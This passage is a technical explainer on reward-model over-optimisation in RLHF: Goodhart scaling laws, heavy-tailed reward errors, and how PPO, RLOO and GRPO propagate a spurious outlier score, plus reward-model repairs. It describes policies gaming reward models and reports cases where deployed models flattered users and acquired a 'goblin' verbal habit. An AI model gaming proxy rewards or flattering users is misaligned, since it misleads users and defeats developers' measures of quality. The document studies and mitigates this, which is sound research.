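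Common biases don't have this limit, because every batch contains examples. They can also lead the policy to rarer errors. If the reward model adds a little to the score for each bullet point, training first favours answers with eight bullets over answers with four. Answers with twenty then become common enough to sample, and they score higher still. The policy can thus reach text that it would almost never have written at the start of training, and the reward model's scores are least reliable on such text.

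### Why the highest scores are disproportionately overestimates

Training favours high scores, and a high score is more likely than an average one to contain a positive error. This is true even if the errors average to zero over all responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Let $u$ be the total error in a score, and let quality and error be independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. Among responses with score $r$, the expected quality is

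$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = r \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}.$$

If quality and error vary equally, half of a high score is error on average. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the highest-scoring of eight responses has an expected score of about 2.0, of which 1.0 is quality and 1.0 is error. The errors of the other seven are below zero on average.

In this model a higher score still means higher expected quality, so stronger selection wastes effort but never makes the responses worse. Gao and colleagues found that real training does make them worse. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using PPO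 or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(a_1 - a_2 d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a_1 - a_2 \log d),$$

where the constants $a_1$ and $a_2$ depend on the method and the proxy. The team chose the best-of-N curve from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. A larger policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, and adding one worked much like stopping early.

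Normal, independent errors can't make quality fall, so at least one of those two assumptions must be wrong. Errors that aren't normally distributed can cause a fall even if they are independent of quality. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exactly right on 999 responses in 1,000 but adds 10 to the remaining one, whatever its quality. A score of 3 then almost always reflects a quality of 3. But a quality above 6 occurs only about once in a billion responses, while the error occurs once in a thousand, so nearly all scores above 6 come from the error and belong to responses of average quality. Selecting for higher scores therefore improves the responses at first, then returns them to average quality.

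### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty protects against errors like the one in the last example. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, true utility plus error, and the answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

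$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{st}\, \Pr(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0.$$

Power laws meet this condition, while normal and exponential distributions don't.

The central theorem assumes that the proxy reward depends only on the finished text and that, under the starting policy, it is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any target $M$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the starting policy below $\varepsilon$. The theorem doesn't require error and utility to be independent.

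The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$, raise the total probability of all responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, and scale down the rest evenly. These responses each score at least $t$, so they add about $c$ or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U > t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the expression shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The table gives the KL divergence for a gain of at least 3 in average reward ($c = 3$).

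| Tail of the reward, $\Pr(U > t)$ | KL divergence at $t = 100$ | KL divergence at $t = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, $t^{-3}$ | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| Exponential, $e^{-t}$ | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 150 | 15,000 |

The power-law policy at the higher threshold changes only 3 responses in 10,000, so its average quality stays almost the same. If true utility is light-tailed, its average under the trained policy approaches its average under the starting policy as the KL divergence goes to zero. "Catastrophic" in the title means that the proxy reward can be arbitrarily high while the policy is no better than before training. The formula for $\pi^*$ also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because $Z(x)$ is infinite for every $\beta$. Even a very strong penalty then leaves the objective without a maximum.

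The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Sampling is a serious obstacle to finding them, because in the power-law example, responses scoring above 10,000 start with a probability of one in a trillion.

With light tails, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain in proxy reward. If error and utility are also independent, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit, as long as utility has no upper bound. This follows from the product formula, where the error's factor has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels and leaves quality tilted by $\exp(q/\beta)$ alone. The error still adds to the KL divergence, which matters if developers cap the total.

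Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that a natural weaker one does not guarantee that quality keeps improving. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 receive scores with a random error of standard deviation 2, and all others receive exact scores. The error is light-tailed and averages to zero at every level of quality. But an exact score of 8 requires a quality of 8, which is so rare that almost every answer scoring 8 has a quality between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues state that expected quality tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because answers with quality near 1 need the smallest error to reach the threshold, but quality still stops improving.

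To find out which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat looked approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. The team then searched for strings that Starling scored highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, and the string is so improbable that doing this would result in a KL divergence of 13.

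These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for those two models, but both models are now old. The 16,000 samples also provide little information about errors rarer than one in 16,000. Finally, the measurements cover the whole reward, so they are only indirect evidence about the error.

The failure did appear when the team added an artificial heavy tail to the reward. They trained Pythia 1B by PPO, treating a reward model as the true utility and adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often "the" occurred. The KL penalty was adjusted automatically to hold a target. The proxy reward passed one billion, and the policy filled its responses with "the". In a separate simulation of best-of-N, quality kept improving up to 65,536 samples when errors were normal. When errors were moderately heavy-tailed, quality usually peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined, even though it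 varied twice as much as error did.

If ordinary reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent, because the features that earn the largest errors also make responses worse. The near-empty openers fit this explanation. Their reward could never exceed 1, which rules out a heavy tail, but a policy that writes "Solution" and stops earns that reward with a worthless response.

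### How much optimisation the data can support

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing over-optimisation in PPO also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't remove the over-optimisation.

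Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Intuitively, comparisons can identify good responses only among those they cover. If quality is normally distributed, the best of $n$ candidates is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the mean, and $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ candidates. The KL budget should therefore grow with $\log M$. A smaller budget gives up some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks over-optimising the proxy.

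The team tested the part of this rule that concerns data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons ($M$). They recorded the highest gold score each proxy could produce on new prompts. The square root of $\log M$ explained 95–99% of the variation in these scores, though plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Under the square-root formula, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The theory assumes normally distributed quality, and the experiments used best-of-N and a direct calculation of $\pi^*$ on sampled responses. The rule still needs to be tested with PPO and human labels.

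### Two habits that reached users

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

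Under exponential tilting, a modest change of weights could have such an effect. Suppose the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 0.8. The total is −0.2, and at $\beta = 0.05$ training divides the odds of flattery by about 55. If the primary reward's weight drops to 0.7, the total becomes +0.1 and training multiplies the odds by about 7. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Lambert's intuition, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, is that reinforcement learning optimises whichever objective is easiest to move.

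Before the release, offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small-scale test seemed to like the model. Their approval was weak evidence of quality, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

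OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to increasingly mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Investigators later found that responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The cause was the reward signal for that personality, which tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

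A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a reward applied to some prompts can also change its responses to others. The formula for $\pi^*$ omits this effect because it treats each prompt separately. When a reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some of the model's own outputs became examples for later supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on these outputs raises the habit's starting probability, and the next round of training multiplies it again. With $\beta = 1$ and a bonus of 1, a word that initially appears in 1% of responses would appear in 2.7% after one round, 6.9% after two and 17% after three, if each round started where the last one ended. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and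 filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, and it used the words even more often than GPT-5.4.

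## How one extreme reward changes an update

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to one prompt, and a reward model scores them 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 9.0. The first seven scores are accurate, but the eighth response also deserves about 1.0, so about 8 points of its score are error. The effect of that error depends on the baseline that the training algorithm subtracts from each score.

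PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward. If the critic predicts 1.0, the outlier's advantage is 8.0 and the best sound response, which scored 1.2, has an advantage of +0.2. The update still reinforces the best sound response, but the outlier has 40 times the weight.

The critic then trains on the same eight scores, whose mean is 2.0. One update rarely moves its prediction all the way to the mean, but if one in eight responses to similar prompts keeps receiving a similarly extreme score, training with squared error will move the prediction to 2.0. Even the best sound response then has an advantage of −0.8, so the update lowers the probability of all seven sound responses.

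### RLOO and GRPO on the same eight scores

Group-based methods have no critic to mislead, but they compute their baseline from the scores themselves. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, proposed it as a simpler replacement for PPO in RLHF. For a group of $G$ responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and mean $\bar r$, the advantage is

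$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar r)^2}.$$

Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the example, $s$ is about 2.65.

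| Score | PPO, critic at 1.0 | PPO, critic at 2.0 | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 (spurious) | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.00 | 2.64 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.91 | −0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.03 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 (three responses) | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.14 | −0.38 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.26 | −0.42 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.37 | −0.45 |

Both group-based methods give every sound response a negative advantage. The outlier doesn't have to be extreme to cause this, because any eighth score above 2.6 raises the group mean above 1.2.

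GRPO does limit the outlier itself. Its advantages sum to 0 and their squares sum to $G$. If the outlier's advantage is $a$, the other $G-1$ advantages sum to $-a$, and their squares sum to at least $a^2/(G-1)$, the value they reach when all of them are equal. Therefore

$$a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

With eight responses, the outlier's advantage has a limit of 2.65, and the example is already close to it. A score of 9,000 would have almost the same effect as a score of 9. As the outlier grows, the advantage of each sound response approaches $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −0.38 here. In a group of two, the limit is 1, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the scores. Scores of 9.0 and 1.2 therefore produce the same advantages as scores of 1.3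 and 1.2.

### What the cap costs the sound responses

GRPO imposes this limit by dividing all eight advantages by a standard deviation that the outlier has inflated. If the eighth response had received the correct reward of 1.0, the advantages of the best and worst sound responses would differ by 3.58. With the outlier, they differ by only 0.15, so the update hardly distinguishes a good answer from a mediocre one.

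Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, measured this loss on stored reward-model scores for mathematics answers. They took 5,000 groups of 16 responses and shifted one score at a time by multiples of 1.165, the standard deviation of all scores in the run. The sound responses kept 14.5% of the original contrast between their advantages after a shift of 4 standard deviations, and 3.6% after a shift of 16. These tests are severe because scores within a group typically had a standard deviation of only 0.165, so even the shift of 4 was 28 times the typical spread within a group.

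Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, proposes using the median instead of the mean as the baseline for small groups, where one high score can easily reverse the signs of other advantages. To show that reversed signs do harm, Kim trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on grade-school arithmetic and flipped the signs of a random fraction of its advantages. Flipping 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4%. The experiment may overstate the damage from a slightly wrong mean, because random flips also affect responses with scores far from the baseline, whereas a small error in the baseline reverses the signs only for those close to it.

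Kim's method also replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. On the eight scores, the median is 1.0 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1. The best sound response gets +2.0, so its value is positive again and it regains its lead over the other sound responses. But the outlier gets +80, because it no longer inflates the denominator. The test tasks were mathematics problems, and the method is riskier with a reward model whose scores have no upper limit.

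Li and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. As long as all responses share one scale and the method subtracts a robust centre from raw scores, a growing outlier must either gain an unlimited advantage or erase the differences among the rest. They avoid both by bending each score's distance $u$ from the centre before computing the scale:

$$\chi_\kappa(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}}.$$

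This function leaves small distances almost unchanged and never exceeds $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$ and the median as the centre (their estimator is more elaborate), a distance of 8 becomes 0.99 and a distance of 0.2 becomes 0.196. After division by the new scale, the outlier's advantage is 2.70 and the best sound response's is 0.53. On the stored scores, the full method kept 52% of the contrast after the largest shift.

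The gain was smaller in actual training, where using the new advantages alone raised average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 percentage point. Large outliers may have been uncommon in those runs, or the policy may have recovered from them in later batches.

### Squared and Huber loss for an error of 8

The outlier also affects PPO's critic. Under the squared loss $\tfrac12 e^2$, the error of 8 has a gradient of 8, 40 times that of an error of 0.2. When the critic predicts about 1.0, the errors on the seven sound rewards cancel, so the outlier alone determines the direction of the critic's update.

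The Huber loss is the usual alternative. It is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold $\tau$:

$$H_\tau(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \tau,\\[2pt] \tau|e| - \tfrac12\tau^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 1$, the error of 8 has a gradient of 1 instead of 8. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) omits the factor ½ from the function, which doubles both gradients and leaves their ratio the same.

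The two losses also lead to different predictions. Squared loss gives the mean, 2.0, while Huber loss gives $8/7 \approx 1.14$, the point where the outlier's limited pull balances that of the seven sound scores. With the Huber baseline, the best sound response keeps a positive advantage, but it is only +0.06, compared with 7.86 for the outlier. Huber loss therefore protects the baseline but does almost nothing to limit the outlier's direct effect on the policy.

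The Huber loss also makes the critic underestimate the expected score when the high score is deserved. If one response in eight really is worth 9, the expected score is 2.0, but the critic's estimate is 1.14. Patterson and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the Huber function to the expected error in each state (here, a prompt and the tokens so far) instead of to each sampled error. A critic with enough capacity then still learns the true expected return. Their approach requires a second learned function to estimate the expected error, and the usual implementations apply the Huber function to sampled errors.

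On small test problems, the robust losses did far better than squared error where the critic couldn't distinguish between different states. Squared error was slightly better on simple random walks without outliers. These results come from prediction in toy environments, so they are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be for a language model.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, hypothesize that training runs collapsed because large rewards increased the variance of returns, which made the critic's regression harder. The critic's poor predictions would then have led to oversized advantages and overly aggressive policy updates.

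### Which tokens receive the surprise

So far each response has had a single advantage. RLOO and GRPO do assign the same advantage to every token, but PPO with generalised advantage estimation does not. Suppose the outlier response has 300 tokens, the critic predicts 1.0 throughout, and there is no KL penalty or discounting. The whole surprise of 8 then occurs at the last token. A token $l$ places earlier receives $8\lambda^l$:

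| Tokens before the end | Weight at $\lambda = 0.95$ | Advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ | Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.62 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 8.0 |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, about half of the total push lands on the last 14 tokens. If the score was wrong because the response broke off mid-sentence, these may be roughly the tokens that caused the error. But if a flattering first line earned the score, the first update mostly reinforces whatever words ended the answer.

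Unlike the advantages, the critic's errors are the same size at every position when its target is the full return, as in the loss given earlier. That return is 9.0 throughout, so the critic has 300 errors of 8 to learn from. A critic that can recognise the flattering line will soon predict a high score from that line onwards. Some implementations instead use the old prediction plus the GAE advantage as the target, so the critic's errors shrink towards the beginning, as the advantages do.

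### What normalisation and clipping limit

PPO implementations usually include several safeguards against large updates. Each limits a different quantity, and none of them checks whether a score is correct.

Batch normalisation controls the overall size of the update by rescaling the advantages to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the eight responses make up the whole batch, normalising the advantages from a critic that predicts 1.0 gives exactly the GRPO column of the table, including the −0.30 for the best sound response. The critic's correct prediction makes no difference because subtracting the batch mean cancels it.

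In a larger batch, an outlier is less likely to flip the signs of the other responses' advantages, but the cap on its own advantage is higher. With one such outlier among 512 responses and the rest spread like the seven sound ones, the best sound response keeps a positive advantage of 0.49, down from 1.67 without the outlier. The outlier's advantage is now 21, which is possible because the cap is $\sqrt{511} \approx 22.6$.

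Normalising rewards by their running mean and standard deviation has a similar limitation. It rescales the scores but preserves their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so a response with a spurious score of 9.0 still receives the highest reward. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, this kind of normalisation did not prevent reward hacking.

PPO's ratio clip limits changes in token probabilities, but only after the first step on each batch. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) examined that first step in eight simulated control tasks and found that extreme advantages were the only source of heavy-tailed gradients. Dividing each gradient by its advantage removed the heavy tails. On later steps, extreme probability ratios also contributed to the heavy tails, and the clip helped. The worst outliers in those tasks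 were negative advantages, so the results only partly match the case of a spuriously high reward.

The clip is seldom active in RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing both it and the critic's clip made no meaningful difference to learning. The probability of a long response can also change a lot even when every token's ratio stays within the clip limits. If an update makes every token of a 300-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 20 times as likely, although each ratio is only 1.01, far below the usual limit of 1.2.

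Many implementations also clip the critic. With $V_{\text{old}}$ for the prediction before the update and $G_t$ for the return, the loss in Garg and colleagues' account is

$$\max\Big\{(V - G_t)^2,\; \big(\mathrm{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon) - G_t\big)^2\Big\}.$$

In the example, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the outlier stops raising the prediction once it has gone from 1.0 to 1.2. This slows the critic's drift but doesn't change the value it drifts toward. Five batches with similar outliers could still take the prediction to 2.0. The first gradient step is again unrestricted.

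Gradient-norm clipping is the last step, and it shrinks the combined gradient of a batch to a set maximum length if it is longer than that. Fu and colleagues use a maximum of 5 for both the policy and the critic. If we assume, for simplicity, that the eight responses contribute perpendicular gradients whose lengths equal the sizes of their advantages when the critic predicts 1.0, the total length is about 8.0. Clipping reduces the outlier's contribution to 5.0 and that of the best sound response from 0.2 to 0.125. The direction of the update doesn't change, and the outlier's contribution is still 40 times that of the best sound response.

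### Why a baseline can't remove the bias

A better baseline might seem able to correct the update. It can make individual updates less erratic, but as long as the advantage uses the actual return, it can't change their average direction. Let $s_t$ be the state before token $y_t$, that is, the prompt and the tokens so far. The policy gradient multiplies the advantage by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, the direction that makes the token more likely. Subtracting a baseline $V(s_t)$ changes the expected gradient by minus

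$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\big[V(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big]
&= V(s_t)\sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}\\
&= V(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\\
&= V(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The prediction doesn't depend on which token the policy picks next, so it can be factored out of the sum. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

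The same argument applies to RLOO, whose baseline comes from independently sampled responses. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) derives RLOO this way. GRPO's group mean includes the response's own score, but this only multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$. Dividing by the standard deviation is a larger departure because it changes the weight of each prompt and each sampled group.

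Now split the score into quality $q$, prompt offset $c$, bias $b$ and noise $e$, as before. The offset drops out by the same proof:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - V)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(q + b + e)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big].$$

The bias remains because it varies with the response. This is true for any critic, including one that perfectly predicts true quality.

In a simplified version of the example, suppose the eight responses are the only possible ones, all equally likely, and the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) for each. The expected gradient for a response's logit is then its score minus 2.0, divided by 8, whatever the baseline. It is +0.875 for the outlier and −0.1 for the best sound response. Even with the critic at 1.0, which gives that response an advantage of +0.2, its probability falls, because probabilities must sum to 1 and the outlier's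 increase has to be offset by decreases elsewhere.

Real policies can write far more than eight responses, so the baseline does matter within a single batch. With the critic at 1.0, the update leaves the probabilities of the seven sound responses roughly unchanged. With the critic at 2.0, it lowers all seven, and some of that probability moves to unscored text. The difference averages out over many batches sampled from the same policy, but PPO changes the policy after every batch, so a run can go wrong before that happens.

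The average squared advantage is a rough measure of the updates' variance, so it shows how much a baseline steadies them. For the eight scores, it is 11.0 with no baseline, 8.0 with the critic at 1.0, and 7.0 with the critic at 2.0. The last value is the lowest a constant baseline can give, because 2.0 is the mean of the scores. By this measure, the critic that has absorbed the outlier is better, though most of the variance remains.

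### How bootstrapping changes the result

The proof requires an exact return, which means $\lambda = 1$ in GAE. At lower values, the critic's later predictions stand in for part of the return, a practice known as bootstrapping. Without a KL penalty or discounting, the advantage of a token with $n$ tokens after it is

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{n}\, r(x,y) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n} \lambda^{l-1}\, V_{t+l} \;-\; V_t.$$

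The last term is an ordinary baseline and cancels on average, but the critic's predictions in the middle do not, because they depend on token $y_t$. With 100 tokens still to come and $\lambda = 0.95$, the actual score gets 0.6% of the weight and the critic's predictions get the other 99.4%.

Suppose a flattering word at token 10 of a 110-token response earns the spurious 8 points. The critic predicts 1.0 before that word, and afterwards it either still predicts 1.0 or has learned to predict 9.0.

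| Prediction after the flattering word | $\lambda$ | Advantage of the word | Advantage of the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 8.0 |
| 9.0 | 1 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| 9.0 | 0.95 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

In the second row, the critic does not detect flattery, so the word that earned the spurious reward receives almost no credit for it. The last token receives 8.0, but any other last token would have received it too, so on average it cancels like a baseline error, though it still adds variance. This effect also depends on the word's distance from the end. If the last token itself causes the spurious reward, it receives the full 8 points at any $\lambda$.

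Once the critic has learned to predict 9.0, the flattering word is no longer protected and immediately receives the full 8 points. InstructGPT starts the critic from the reward model's weights, which may speed up this learning.

According to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, setting $\lambda$ below 1 biases the gradient only if the critic is inaccurate, which here means that it fails to predict the proxy return. An accurate critic therefore passes on the reward model's bias in full. Critics built to resist outliers are deliberately inaccurate in this sense, because they aim to predict only the deserved part of the score. This inaccuracy can change the expected update only when $\lambda$ is below 1.

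Ahmadian and colleagues compared four values of $\lambda$ in PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They conclude that bootstrapping adds needless bias in RLHF, where a pretrained policy already keeps the variance low. But their curves show the proxy reward, which would also fall if a critic were filtering out spurious reward. The comparison is good evidence that an ordinary critic makes PPO worse at maximising its reward model's scores, but it doesn't show which setting produces better answers.

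## The view that the reward model should be repaired

Since no baseline can remove a bias from the average update, some researchers want to remove it from the score itself. Their strongest argument is that every later step relies on the score. A stronger KL penalty reduces the influence of spurious reward on the policy, but it reduces the influence of quality just as much. If a flattering wrong answer outscores a plain correct one, capping the score won't put the correct one ahead. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, argue that all preference information reaches the policy through the reward model, so its errors pass directly into training.

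In the example of eight responses, correcting one score from 9.0 to 1.0 would fix the updates of PPO, RLOO and GRPO without changing the algorithms. A repaired reward model would also help where no policy update takes place. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) points out that developers reuse reward models to rank responses and to guide a model as it generates text.

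### Separating quality from a nuisance feature

If developers already know which feature earns spurious reward, they can have the reward model score it separately. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) splits the reward model's output into a quality component and a length component. This method only deals with length, and developers can't anticipate every feature that a policy might exploit.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that doesn't require naming the feature. Its model, CausalRM, computes the usual hidden state $h(x,y)$, and an encoder converts it into two lists of numbers, $z^c$ for features that cause a preference and $z^{nc}$ for everything else. The score is a weighted sum of $z^c$ alone, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

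Further terms in the loss control what each list contains. A KL penalty on each list penalizes storing information there. A decoder reconstructs $h$ from both lists together, and its reconstruction error penalizes discarding information. An additional output, the adversary, learns to predict the preferred response from $z^{nc}$, while the encoder is trained to make this prediction fail.

A weakness of this objective is that nothing in it separates a feature that causes preferences from one that is only correlated with them. If annotators prefer longer answers, length helps to predict their choices, so the adversarial term pushes length out of $z^{nc}$, and the Bradley–Terry loss is lower when $z^c$ keeps it. The KL penalty would remove length from $z^c$ only if keeping it reduced the prediction loss by less than it increased the penalty.

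The results are still good. For mathematics, the team built the reward models and policies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained the policies with PPO. They compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two alternatives. GoalRM learns its representations by contrasting preferred and rejected responses, and InfoRM penalises stored information but doesn't split it into two lists. The table shows averages over three runs. The familiar tests are GSM8K and MATH, which the training problems came from, and the unfamiliar tests are five other sets.

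| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly, familiar | Policy's accuracy, familiar | Pairs ranked correctly, unfamiliar | Policy's accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | – | 66.9% | – | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

CausalRM produced the best policies, but GoalRM achieved most of the gain. InfoRM ranked pairs almost as accurately as the standard model, yet its policy ended up about 20 points worse on the familiar tests. During training, InfoRM's proxy reward diverged sharply from the accuracy of the policy's answers, while CausalRM's proxy reward followed that accuracy.

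For dialogue, the team used Qwen2.5-7B and Anthropic's preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The language model Qwen3-Max judged the CausalRM policy's answers better than the standard policy's in 54.8% of comparisons, worse in 12.1%, and tied in the rest. It judged them better than the GoalRM policy's in 42.3% and worse in 16.1%.

The team also planted a bias in the training data by adding the opener "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the opener, that answer was preferred 94% of the time. Compared with training on clean data, the planted bias lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points on test pairs where the opener didn't indicate which answer was preferred. The team calls this a test of sycophancy, but a fixed opener is much easier to isolate than agreement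 with a user's false belief.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out when such a separation is possible in principle. If developers can measure the nuisance feature, a model can recover everything statistically independent of it, provided that the feature has enough influence on the rest. However, if the nuisance feature is length and thorough answers tend to be longer, the model discards thoroughness too, because it isn't independent of length.

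When no nuisance feature has been measured, the method relies on differences between annotators. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of factors, and it looks for the factors that all annotators use. The guarantee holds only if every annotator responds to all the legitimate factors and no spurious factor influences every annotator. If all annotators like flattery, for example, the data can't distinguish it from a real merit.

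### Combining several reward models

Another repair is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If one of five models gives a poor answer 9.0 and the others give it 1.0, the average is 2.6 and the lowest score is 1.0. Taking the lowest score removes this outlier, but it also removes a deserved high score when a single model wrongly scores the answer low.

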